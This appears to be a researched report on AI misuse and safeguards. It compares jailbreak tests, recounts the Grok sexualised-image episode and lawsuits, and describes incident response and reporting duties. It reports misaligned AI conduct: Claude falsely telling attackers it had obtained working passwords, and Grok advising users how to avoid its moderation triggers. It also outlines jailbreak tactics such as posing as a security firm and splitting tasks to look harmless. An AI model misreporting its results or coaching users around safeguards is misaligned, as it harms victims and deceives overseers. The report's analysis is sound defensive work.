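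A model held only in the sense that these testers did not break it under these conditions. One of Anthropic's filter systems had also held against paid participants before outside experts got past it. Even so, the difference between the four models is important. FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard alongside the results, built entirely from defences that other developers already use, so a company whose model can be broken for $300 can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better.

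### Why these figures do not make a ranking

Claude usually refused CCDH's testers, gave GAO's investigators a plan, and complied with Cisco's testers within five turns. FAR.AI did not get past the safeguards of a later version in its test. These results can all be accurate, because the testers used different versions of Claude, asked about different subjects and put in different amounts of effort. Citing only some of the results could make Claude look either safe or unsafe.

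The three also counted different things. CCDH counted individual responses that helped a supposed teenager. GAO wanted a whole plan that someone could probably carry out. AISI looks for a method that works across a whole category and keeps the answers accurate, which is much harder than getting one bad answer. A system that takes an expert seven hours to break by AISI's standard might still give a single forbidden answer within minutes.

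There is also no fixed way to convert between these units. Converting a success rate like Cisco's into hours like AISI's would require knowing how long each attempt takes and how much the attacker learns from each failure. Converting hours into dollars would require knowing the attacker's wages, or the price of the software and accounts that replace the attacker's labor. The testers' skill matters too, because a novice may need a weekend to do what an expert does in ten minutes.

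Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, so the gap between them probably reflects a real difference in protection against those attacks. CCDH also tested ten chatbots on the same scenarios. The most useful comparison for a firm may be between its new model and its previous one, tested by the same people with the same time and budget. Both tests should let the attackers adapt their methods.

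### What is an imperfect safeguard worth?

If a determined person can get past the safeguards in a day, it is fair to ask why firms should pay for them and why honest users should put up with wrong refusals. The usual answer is that safeguards still make attacks harder and slower, and create chances to detect them.

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which software companies can repair weaknesses and governments can prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if it will eventually fail.

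The main objection is that attackers can use open-weight models instead. As the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges, anyone can download one, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't fix a copy on someone else's computer or ban that person from using it, so b in the earlier formula is zero and the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For cybersecurity, then, even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model would only delay general access to an ability, perhaps by half a year, though that is long enough to repair a great deal of software.

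Attackers can also use search engines instead of a chatbot. GAO's investigators obtained only information that was already available, so a patient attacker could have assembled it without a chatbot. A chatbot adds least when the facts are easy to find and the attacker knows what to do with them. It is more useful when the attacker has to choose among thousands of documents, fit the pieces together or work out why something has failed, since a list of search results mostly can't help with these tasks.

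Both objections assume that attackers will look for the best available tool, but many apparently use whatever is familiar. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed. These cases show that some dangerous people use well-known services, where a firm has at least a chance to refuse them and notice what they are doing, though they don't show that safeguards changed the outcome. An attacker who switches to a model on their own computer gives up convenience and some capability but escapes the firm's attention.

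The value of a safeguard therefore depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Having the newest model refuse to write a scam letter achieves very little if a two-year-old open model can write it well. But when only the newest models have an ability, delaying its misuse by several months could justify spending a lot of money and wrongly refusing some requests. Well-protected services also gain less from their efforts if attackers can get past the safeguards on a competitor's equally capable model for $300, since some attackers will switch.

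### What a trial with novices can settle

How much jailbreaks and safeguards matter depends on how much AI help adds to what a person could do anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. It found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

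This is better evidence about practical danger than any attack success rate, because the researchers observed what people managed to do. It counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. A chatbot may give correct instructions, but its user still needs manual skill and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong.

However, a trial can fail to find a significant effect even when there is one. If 10% of novices could complete a set of tasks without AI and 20% could with it, a trial with 153 people split evenly between the two groups would miss the improvement more often than not. The trial can show that a very large benefit is unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter if millions of people have access to the model.

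The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a large benefit on a different task, writing a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). People without a scientific background used either frontier models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. The two findings are compatible, since writing down a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. AISI also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because keen or able participants asked more questions.

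The trial by Hong and colleagues also doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 help, or how much they help a trained biologist with one difficult step. It didn't cover fraud, hacking or abusive images, where the model's output may be all an attacker needs. To measure the value of a safeguard, researchers would have to compare people using a protected model with people using the same model without the safeguard, and with others who had only an open-weight model or a search engine. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improved, because a safeguard that prevents no harm with a weak model may become important with a stronger one.

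## What happened when Grok's image editor was misused?

A fake sexual image of a colleague can do harm by itself, so a person who wants one needs no laboratory or expertise. Most of the effort lies in getting past the model's safeguards. The main dispute about Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk launched in 2023, is whether most users had to make any effort to get past them.

### From launch to lawsuits

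Musk's AI company xAI developed Grok and distributed it through his social network, X. On December 29, 2025, X added a feature for editing real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could tag Grok's account in a reply to someone else's post and ask for an edited version of the picture. Many asked Grok to undress women, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

Because the editor was inside a social network, an abuser could find a photograph, alter it and show it to an audience in one place. X and Grok had about 550 million monthly users, of whom about 117 million had used Grok's AI features, according to company filings cited in Oregon's complaint (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

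Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), and other countries launched or widened investigations. On January 9, 2026, the company limited the feature to paying users. On January 14, X's safety account announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also said it was blocking images of people in such clothing "where it's illegal", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

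Musk described a narrower ban the same day, in a post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). He wrote that users who had turned on adult content should be able to generate upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, and that the limits would vary with local law.

The new measures did not stop the abuse. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when testers warned it that the subjects had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same kind of edit. The company did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

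The lawsuits all concern the same product, but they name different companies because ownership changed during 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. SpaceX also owns X Corp., which runs the social network. Lawsuits from early 2026 therefore name xAI, while those that Virginia and Oregon filed on November 23 name SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies with the new name.

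### How many images were there?

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after the launch, or 190 a minute. It rests on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, taken by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It estimated that some 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children.

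The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the total. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a sample of 20,000 images and a proportion of 65%, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Its margin of error is roughly a fifth, which gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000 images.

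Mistakes in classifying the images could matter more than sampling error. If CCDH found every sexualised image but also wrongly counted 5% of the harmless ones, its total would be about 85,000 too high, nearly three times the margin from sampling. It is also unclear how much of the classification was done by people. The Decoder's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both descriptions could be true if people checked the software's labels.

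CCDH's definition of a sexualized image is also broad, covering realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The 3 million images are therefore not all nudes, and an unknown number may show invented people or users who edited their own photographs. Some of the 23,000 images may show adults who look young, and others may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

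In a separate count, The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The count covered nine days and left out men, so it should be lower than CCDH's, but 1.8 million is still a large number for a feature less than two weeks old.

CCDH's count ends on January 8 or 9, depending on the report, so it can't show whether the paywall or the later restrictions helped. On January 14, X said that it removes CSAM and non-consensual nudity as high-priority content. The next day, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. That is only about 29 images, but if the sample was typical, more than 6,000 remained.

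### What the child-exploitation reports show

US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Oregon uses xAI's reports as evidence against the company.

According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The timing fits a surge in abuse after the editor's launch, but the figures do not measure how much abusive material Grok made. A report can concern an old picture that someone uploaded, or an adult who approached a child in a message. A company that improves its detection will file more reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

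xAI's own figures allow a rough division of the January total. In a letter of April 22 to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, wrote that the company had filed over 127,000 reports so far that year. Even if it had filed all of them in January, X Corp. must have filed about 93,000 of that month's reports. Some of X Corp.'s reports may concern pictures that Grok made and users posted, so this division does not isolate Grok's part either.

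Resubmitted reports may also have raised the January total. Fernández wrote that by January 10 xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users, with fuller information. If the complaint's figures count these as new reports, part of the increase comes from cases xAI had already reported.

Oregon also alleges that xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) attributes this to missing information about users. NCMEC raised the problem with xAI's staff and then had to take it to X Corp. before xAI resubmitted its past reports. Fernández gives a more favourable account, writing that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting after receiving the feedback. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* credits xAI with significant improvement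 in early 2026.

These failures were serious because they made it harder for the police to find offenders, but they are little evidence of whether Grok refused abusive requests. The editor also appeared on X only when 2025 was nearly over. The figures are better evidence of what xAI knew, because a company that had filed 135,000 such reports had ample reason to expect that some people would use a new photo editor to sexualise children. The reports also show that xAI was detecting some suspected exploitation, which partly answers the charge that it did nothing.

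Raw totals are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that never looked for abuse could report almost none. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, while xAI had filed more than 127,000 by late April. Amazon's AI services filed more than 1.1 million in 2025, but these came from checks of training data and gave investigators nothing to act on.

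### The two accounts

The states that sued blame the company's design decisions. The company responded to the lawsuits in a public statement on November 23, in which it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed the people who had tried to make it.

| Issue | The company | Virginia and Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Users deliberately broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" | The companies left out ordinary protections in order to attract users |
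| Filters | Classifiers screen every prompt and check every output | Oregon alleges inadequate filtering of both; Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results |
| Response | It tightened protections promptly and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics | The paywall made the abuse profitable, and the companies were slow to deal with jailbreaks that users shared openly |
| Sexual content | The rules ban sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without consent | "Spicy" mode was a selling point, and weak safeguards were part of its appeal |

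The company's statement describes its classifiers in the present tense, so it does not establish that the same checks covered the editor on December 29, the date that matters most. The statement also concerns "explicit" images, whereas CCDH's count includes images of people in bikinis and underwear. A filter built to stop nudity could have worked as intended and still let through hundreds of thousands of pictures that humiliated the women in them.

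The company introduced technical restrictions 16 days after the launch, and whether that was prompt depends on the standard. CCDH's figures average about 270,000 sexualised images a day over the first 11 days. Building a new classifier could reasonably take two weeks, but the company could have switched the editor off in the meantime. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that Musk at first laughed at the altered images and praised X's user growth.

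Oregon says Grok lacked several protections it calls standard in the industry, including adequate red-teaming before release, independent outside evaluation, and effective monitoring of the methods users develop to get around restrictions. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products not to make sexualised images at all, and that xAI declined to do the same. It points to xAI's early promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. The comparison with competitors has some support, because OpenAI was already checking both prompts and finished pictures before Grok's editor appeared on X. OpenAI's checks also miss some forbidden images, however.

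Virginia also relies on instructions that xAI published for Grok. According to the complaint, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is under 18. Some teenagers are 18 or 19, but this is a dangerous instruction for a system that can make sexual images.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so apart from the tests by Virginia's own investigators, they do not independently confirm the press reports. According to Popular AI, those tests took place shortly before the state sued, which would mean that moderation was still unreliable many months after the January restrictions.

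### Did users get past anything?

Users did several different things with Grok, and the company's account of deliberate circumvention fits some of them much better than others.

In the first two weeks, many people apparently just asked Grok in ordinary words to put a stranger in a bikini. Grok seems to have had no effective safeguard against such edits, since X announced a measure against them only on January 14. The edits may even have been permitted, because the company's rules against "explicit" images do not clearly cover swimwear. The rules did forbid nude pictures of real people. If Grok complied with a plain request for one, its safeguard was absent or had failed, but the user had still not worked around anything.

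The number of images also makes it unlikely that most came from users circumventing safeguards. GAO's investigators, who improvised ways past four chatbots, needed hours for each. Some jailbreaks take seconds once shared, so a large number alone doesn't prove that users simply asked for the images. But Grok was producing 190 sexualised images a minute almost as soon as the feature appeared, which is much easier to explain if asking was enough.

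The company let users depict at least invented adults in "Spicy" mode. In their accounts of the lawsuits, Silverman describes the mode as turning AI-generated images into sexualised video clips, while Claims Journal reports that it could also start from an existing photograph of a person. If so, a user who uploaded a photograph of a real person and chose that mode was using a feature the company had provided. The user may have broken the terms of service, but those terms are a safeguard only if something enforces them.

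Sexual images of children were never a permitted use. A user who obtained one circumvented a safeguard only if they disguised the request to get it past a filter, rather than asking plainly. This distinction doesn't excuse the user, who may have committed a serious crime either way, but it affects what the company can say about its own protections.

Paying for a subscription after January 9 was not circumvention either, because the paywall restricted who could use the editor, not which pictures it could make. The paywall would have reduced the number of people who could try to misuse the editor, and it may have deterred some abusers because a payment makes a person easier to identify. But Virginia alleges that users kept making abusive images and that the company now earned money from them.

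After January 14, some users could reportedly still get the same results from Grok's separate app and website. X's announcement concerned the @Grok account on X. If the company had put no equivalent block on the app, people who moved there had found a gap in its protection. Its description of them is fairer if it had meant to block the edits everywhere and they found a way around the block. The phrase "where it's illegal" also means that a user in a place without such a law may have been doing what the company allowed.

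The company's account is strongest for people who traded jailbreak prompts, who knew that Grok had limits and set out to defeat them. That is clearly circumvention. Virginia complains that the company failed to act promptly against methods these users were sharing openly. Both claims can be true, since a firm can read the same public posts and fix the weakness whatever the attackers intend.

Virginia's investigators reported that Grok itself would advise users to avoid the words that triggered its moderation, according to the complaint. A user who followed that advice was circumventing a safeguard, since the purpose was to evade a block. But the product had supplied the method, so it would be odd to describe the user as working "aggressively". The advice also suggests that the moderation depended too much on particular words, and a check on the finished picture should have covered that weakness.

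Reuters' tests in February are the clearest evidence of a failed safeguard. Grok edited the photographs even though the testers told it that the people in them had not consented. An image editor usually has no information about whether someone has agreed to an edit, and a real abuser would have no reason to mention a lack of consent.

The public evidence favors the states' explanation of the first two weeks, though the company is right that some users deliberately defeated its limits. Nobody outside the company can say what share of the images those users made. CCDH studied the images, not the requests behind them. The company's records, if it kept them, could largely settle the matter by showing how many of the sampled images came from plain requests and which of those its filters had flagged.

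### Where the inquiries and lawsuits stand

Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has given an update on its Grok investigation. The findings it describes concern X's handling of suspected hate and terror content, not Grok. Ofcom said X was reviewing such content faster but remained concerned about how effectively X removes illegal material.

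The European Commission and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened inquiries into Grok early in 2026, and French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include Grok. Opening an inquiry does not establish that a company broke the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation in January, as MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026) reports. Bonta said X appeared to be facilitating the large-scale production of deepfakes used to harass people. Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, so California had not sued by November 23.

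Victims sued much sooner. On January 23, a woman identified as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in the federal court in San Jose. Three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) there on March 16. This is apparently the case Dupré describes, in which three Tennessee teenagers sued and one said abusers had used her yearbook and homecoming photographs. In late November, press reports still presented the class-action claims as allegations.

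By then SpaceX faced more than a dozen lawsuits from people who said Grok had generated sexual images of them, as adults or as minors. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of herself. The company denies her claims and argues that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach anyone's privacy, a defence that would apply whether or not users got past a safeguard.

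Baltimore also sued xAI before the states did, on March 24. Its lawyers told Reuters that it was the largest city to do so (Insurance Journal, 2026). The city accused xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use, much as Virginia and Oregon later did under their own consumer protection laws.

Before Virginia and Oregon sued, SpaceX had already told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia's case is in the Richmond circuit court and Oregon's is in Multnomah County. Both were unresolved on December 2, 2026.

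## What must a firm do once misuse gets through?

xAI took 16 days to block the edits that had flooded X with sexualised pictures of real people. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every user on the day a government order arrived. Most responses to misuse are less drastic than Anthropic's, and firms usually adapt the procedures that security teams already follow after a break-in. NIST publishes the standard American guide to those procedures, Special Publication 800-61. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, adapts them to AI systems.

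### From the first alert to the review

A firm may learn of misuse from its own classifiers, a user's complaint, an outside researcher or a newspaper. It can only investigate what it has recorded. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time, the account, the prompt, the answer, the model version and any outside tools the model used. The version matters because firms change their models often, and an investigator needs to know whether a given fix was in place when the model gave the answer.

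The firm next needs to confirm that the reported method works. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that it doesn't, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a method succeeds once in 20 tries on average, ten independent attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and the tester may wrongly close the case.

The firm also has to judge how serious the method is. Anthropic's draft severity scale produces a minimum score, which reviewers may raise but not lower, for example if no fix will be available soon. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests also asking whether the method works in one exchange, over a long conversation, or while the model carries out an extended task. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 in hours but needed days to extend it to longer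 tasks.

Confirming the reported jailbreak proved difficult in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. CNAS instead describes the suspension order as a response to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic and the government still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

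A firm needs to preserve evidence before it contains the misuse, because containment measures such as clearing a model's memory or deleting an account can erase the record of what the attacker did. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises making forensic copies first. It also stresses keeping the model's exact answers, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time.

Keeping everyone's conversations to investigate misuse intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and said the change carried "real costs" with customers. Thirty days may also be too short, because a firm that notices a campaign in its third month will already have deleted the earliest records. Child sexual abuse material needs stricter handling. US law requires a provider to preserve the material in its report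 for a year, and the firm must tightly limit which employees can see it.

A firm can start containing misuse with measures that affect few people, such as banning the accounts involved, limiting how fast suspicious accounts can send requests, or adding an emergency filter. If that isn't enough, it can switch off a feature, go back to an earlier model or require proof of identity. Switching off Grok's photo editor, for example, would have left the chatbot running. Withdrawing the whole model is the last resort.

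Somebody must have the authority to take a model offline, even at night and on weekends. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, engineers carry it out, lawyers are consulted, and the communications team is only informed. This is sensible because a firm that must first agree on a press statement will act too late. The coalition also suggests rehearsing with realistic scenarios every quarter.

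After correcting the weakness, the firm restores service in stages and monitors it more closely than usual. The coalition recommends a review within one to two weeks of the resolution to find causes, not assign blame. Reviewers should establish whether the design was wrong, someone implemented a safeguard badly, staff made a mistake, or the attacker used a new technique, because each calls for a different repair.

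### Why a fix for a jailbreak is only partial

Ordinary software flaws can also go unfixed for a long time. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens in software built on a protocol Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for five, but many others did not have one yet. But an engineer who finds such a flaw can usually identify the faulty lines of code and replace them. A correct replacement stops the same attack on every computer that installs it.

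A model or its classifier learns an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to block, and a jailbreak is a request that should be blocked but falls on the answer side. A firm can therefore rarely fix one by replacing faulty lines of code. Training on the jailbreak moves the boundary around that example, but similar requests may still get through, and some harmless ones may now be blocked. CNAS likewise says that better data sharpens the boundary but no model generalises perfectly.

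Testing a fix therefore means estimating a probability. If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly

3/n.

A tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to conclude that a method now works less than 1% of the time. Even then, the conclusion covers only the wordings tested. The firm should also try variants that the people who built the fix have not seen, and rerun a large sample of ordinary requests to count new false alarms.

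Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more requests in routine coding, which affects programmers who were doing nothing wrong. If one attempt in a hundred still got through at random, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 70 tries. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so the remaining 1% may matter very little.

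Some security specialists thought there was nothing to repair. According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report behind the government's order and thought the model was working as intended. A passage Willison quotes argues that the prompts were defensive requests, and that the ability they used could not be removed "without making the model worse at fixing bugs". This is a strong objection to the repair, because if attackers and defenders need the same answer and weaker models already give it, blocking it would hinder defenders somewhat but barely affect attackers.

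Fixes add up over time. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is too low because the model's suspension cut testing short. The drop from 130 to 91 is more reliable, but it means that 70% as many known jailbreaks still worked on Opus 4.8 as on Opus 4.7.

A firm that repairs its newest model may leave older ones exposed. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after a long conversation, a journalist got Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The plan included 135 fake personas and 3,000 more accounts to post comments. Anthropic had released several stronger models by then. Attackers can choose any model that is still available, so the firm has to extend a fix to every model it offers or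 retire the ones it can't fix.

### The hacking campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to break into organisations. China's government rejected the accusation. Anthropic reported on November 13 that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a few of them.

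The attackers had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. A human hacker couldn't work that fast, so speed can be a warning sign, though legitimate automated testing is also fast.

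Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It did not publicly name the organisations or the authorities. Claude Code stayed available to everyone else, which was reasonable because the misuse came from a limited set of accounts.

When a firm bans accounts one at a time, the first ban warns the rest of the group. If Anthropic had waited, it would have learned more about the group and might have been able to ban all the accounts at once, but the intrusions would have continued in the meantime. When outsiders are being harmed, acting early is usually better.

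The investigation also had to separate what Claude had done from what it claimed. Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who counted the successes in Claude's own messages would have overstated the damage and might have alarmed organisations that nobody had broken into. Investigators can check such claims by comparing the conversation with the records of the systems under attack. Those records usually belong to other organisations, which is another reason to contact possible victims early.

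Anthropic then expanded its detection, improved its classifiers for malicious activity and began developing systems to spot automated attacks sooner. These measures mainly shorten the time before someone notices an attack, and none of them prevents another group from telling the same lie.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses or file signatures. Defenders elsewhere could have searched their own networks for these traces, and outsiders could have used them to check parts of the story. Anthropic may have shared them privately. Its public account describes what it believes happened and how it says it responded, but outsiders can't use that account to confirm who the attackers were or how much Claude helped them.

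### What OpenAI's reports add

OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since early 2024. The cases in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, show how limited an account ban can be. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In other parts of the wider effort, the operators ran Chinese models on their own computers.

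The account was evidently still open after the refusal, and OpenAI learned far more from the later requests than from the first. It would have missed that information if it had banned the account immediately. A firm can sometimes justify watching an account a little longer, provided the model isn't giving it harmful help and nobody is in immediate danger. The firm should set a time limit so that observation doesn't become an excuse for doing nothing.

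In fraud cases, a firm may help victims more by quickly alerting advertising companies and banks than by improving its model again. OpenAI, for example, banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer behind a fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The operators bought social media advertisements, moved their targets to the messaging service Telegram and took payments through banks and digital wallets. OpenAI could stop only their use of its own models, while advertising companies and banks could have stopped much more of the scheme.

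OpenAI makes cautious claims about how much harm its users did. Its main evidence is what scammers typed into the chatbot, and they may have exaggerated their earnings. It also found that posts from the same AI-generated batch could attract tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on which account posted them. The reports are useful for learning how criminals work, but they can't establish how common misuse is because they contain only cases that OpenAI detected and chose to publish.

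### When an outside researcher reports a weakness

In ordinary software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the maker time to repair it and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a repair is ready. The deadline keeps firms from ignoring reports. It works less well for jailbreaks, because the repair may never be complete and anyone can copy and use a published prompt. A researcher can still describe the weakness in general terms and leave out the working prompt.

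In late 2026, a researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found seven ways to jailbreak language models and obtained dangerous information about weapons and drugs. Two of the methods worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, he tried one again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his further reports.

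The method was called Inception. A jailbreak of that name had been public since April 2025, when CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned that it affected several companies' services. Anthropic therefore had time to prepare for it.

A jailbreak can return even after a firm has fixed it in good faith. The firm may have repaired one model and later released another, or accidentally weakened an older protection when it changed a classifier. But the researcher's complaint is about identical prompts, which are easy to catch. A firm can store every reported prompt and test each new version against the whole collection before release, as software teams routinely do with old bugs. If the researcher's account is right, Anthropic either didn't run such a test or ran it and accepted the result.

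This is his account, and we can't tell from the successful prompts whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. Anthropic may have judged them too minor for further work, but it should still have told him so. A researcher who hears nothing has little reason to report privately next time. Mindgard had a similar experience with OpenAI over violent images from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's reporting channels may also have been too narrow. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, but these answers concerned weapons and drugs. A firm can pay for reports on selected subjects, but it needs one public address for everything else and someone responsible for acknowledging each report and explaining the outcome.

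The same jailbreak often works on several firms' models, so reporting it to one firm leaves the others exposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats jailbreaks as vulnerabilities that its members can share information about, but it has no role in mandatory reporting. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a playbook for voluntary cooperation between government and industry on AI security incidents. CNAS proposes a standing government process to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test variants on other firms' models and decide when to publish. This might have prevented much of the confusion over Fable 5, because officials would have had a test result before they chose a response.

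### Which reports does the law require?

Under most reporting laws, whether a firm must report misuse depends on the harm that follows or the kind of material involved. Defeating a safeguard is seldom enough on its own to trigger the duty. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026, including New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does an ordinary jailbreak count? |
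|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual exploitation | The provider learns of apparent CSAM or certain related crimes | NCMEC's CyberTipline | As soon as reasonably possible | Only if it involves such material or crimes |
| Take It Down Act (US) | A valid removal request concerning an intimate image, real or AI-generated, shared without consent | The platform, which must remove it | 48 hours | Only if the image is on a covered platform |
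| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority, such as the police, in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost never |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A comparable safety incident | The state's new AI oversight office | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | Almost never |
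| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | Only if serious harm follows |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Only if serious harm follows |
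| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | Data protection authority; the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for individuals | Only if it exposes personal data |

If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon but does nothing with the answer, none of the rules in the table would normally require the firm to report it. The same is true if a journalist obtains the instructions and publishes a story about it. The firm might have separately promised to tell somebody, as Anthropic promised the US government after the Fable 5 episode.

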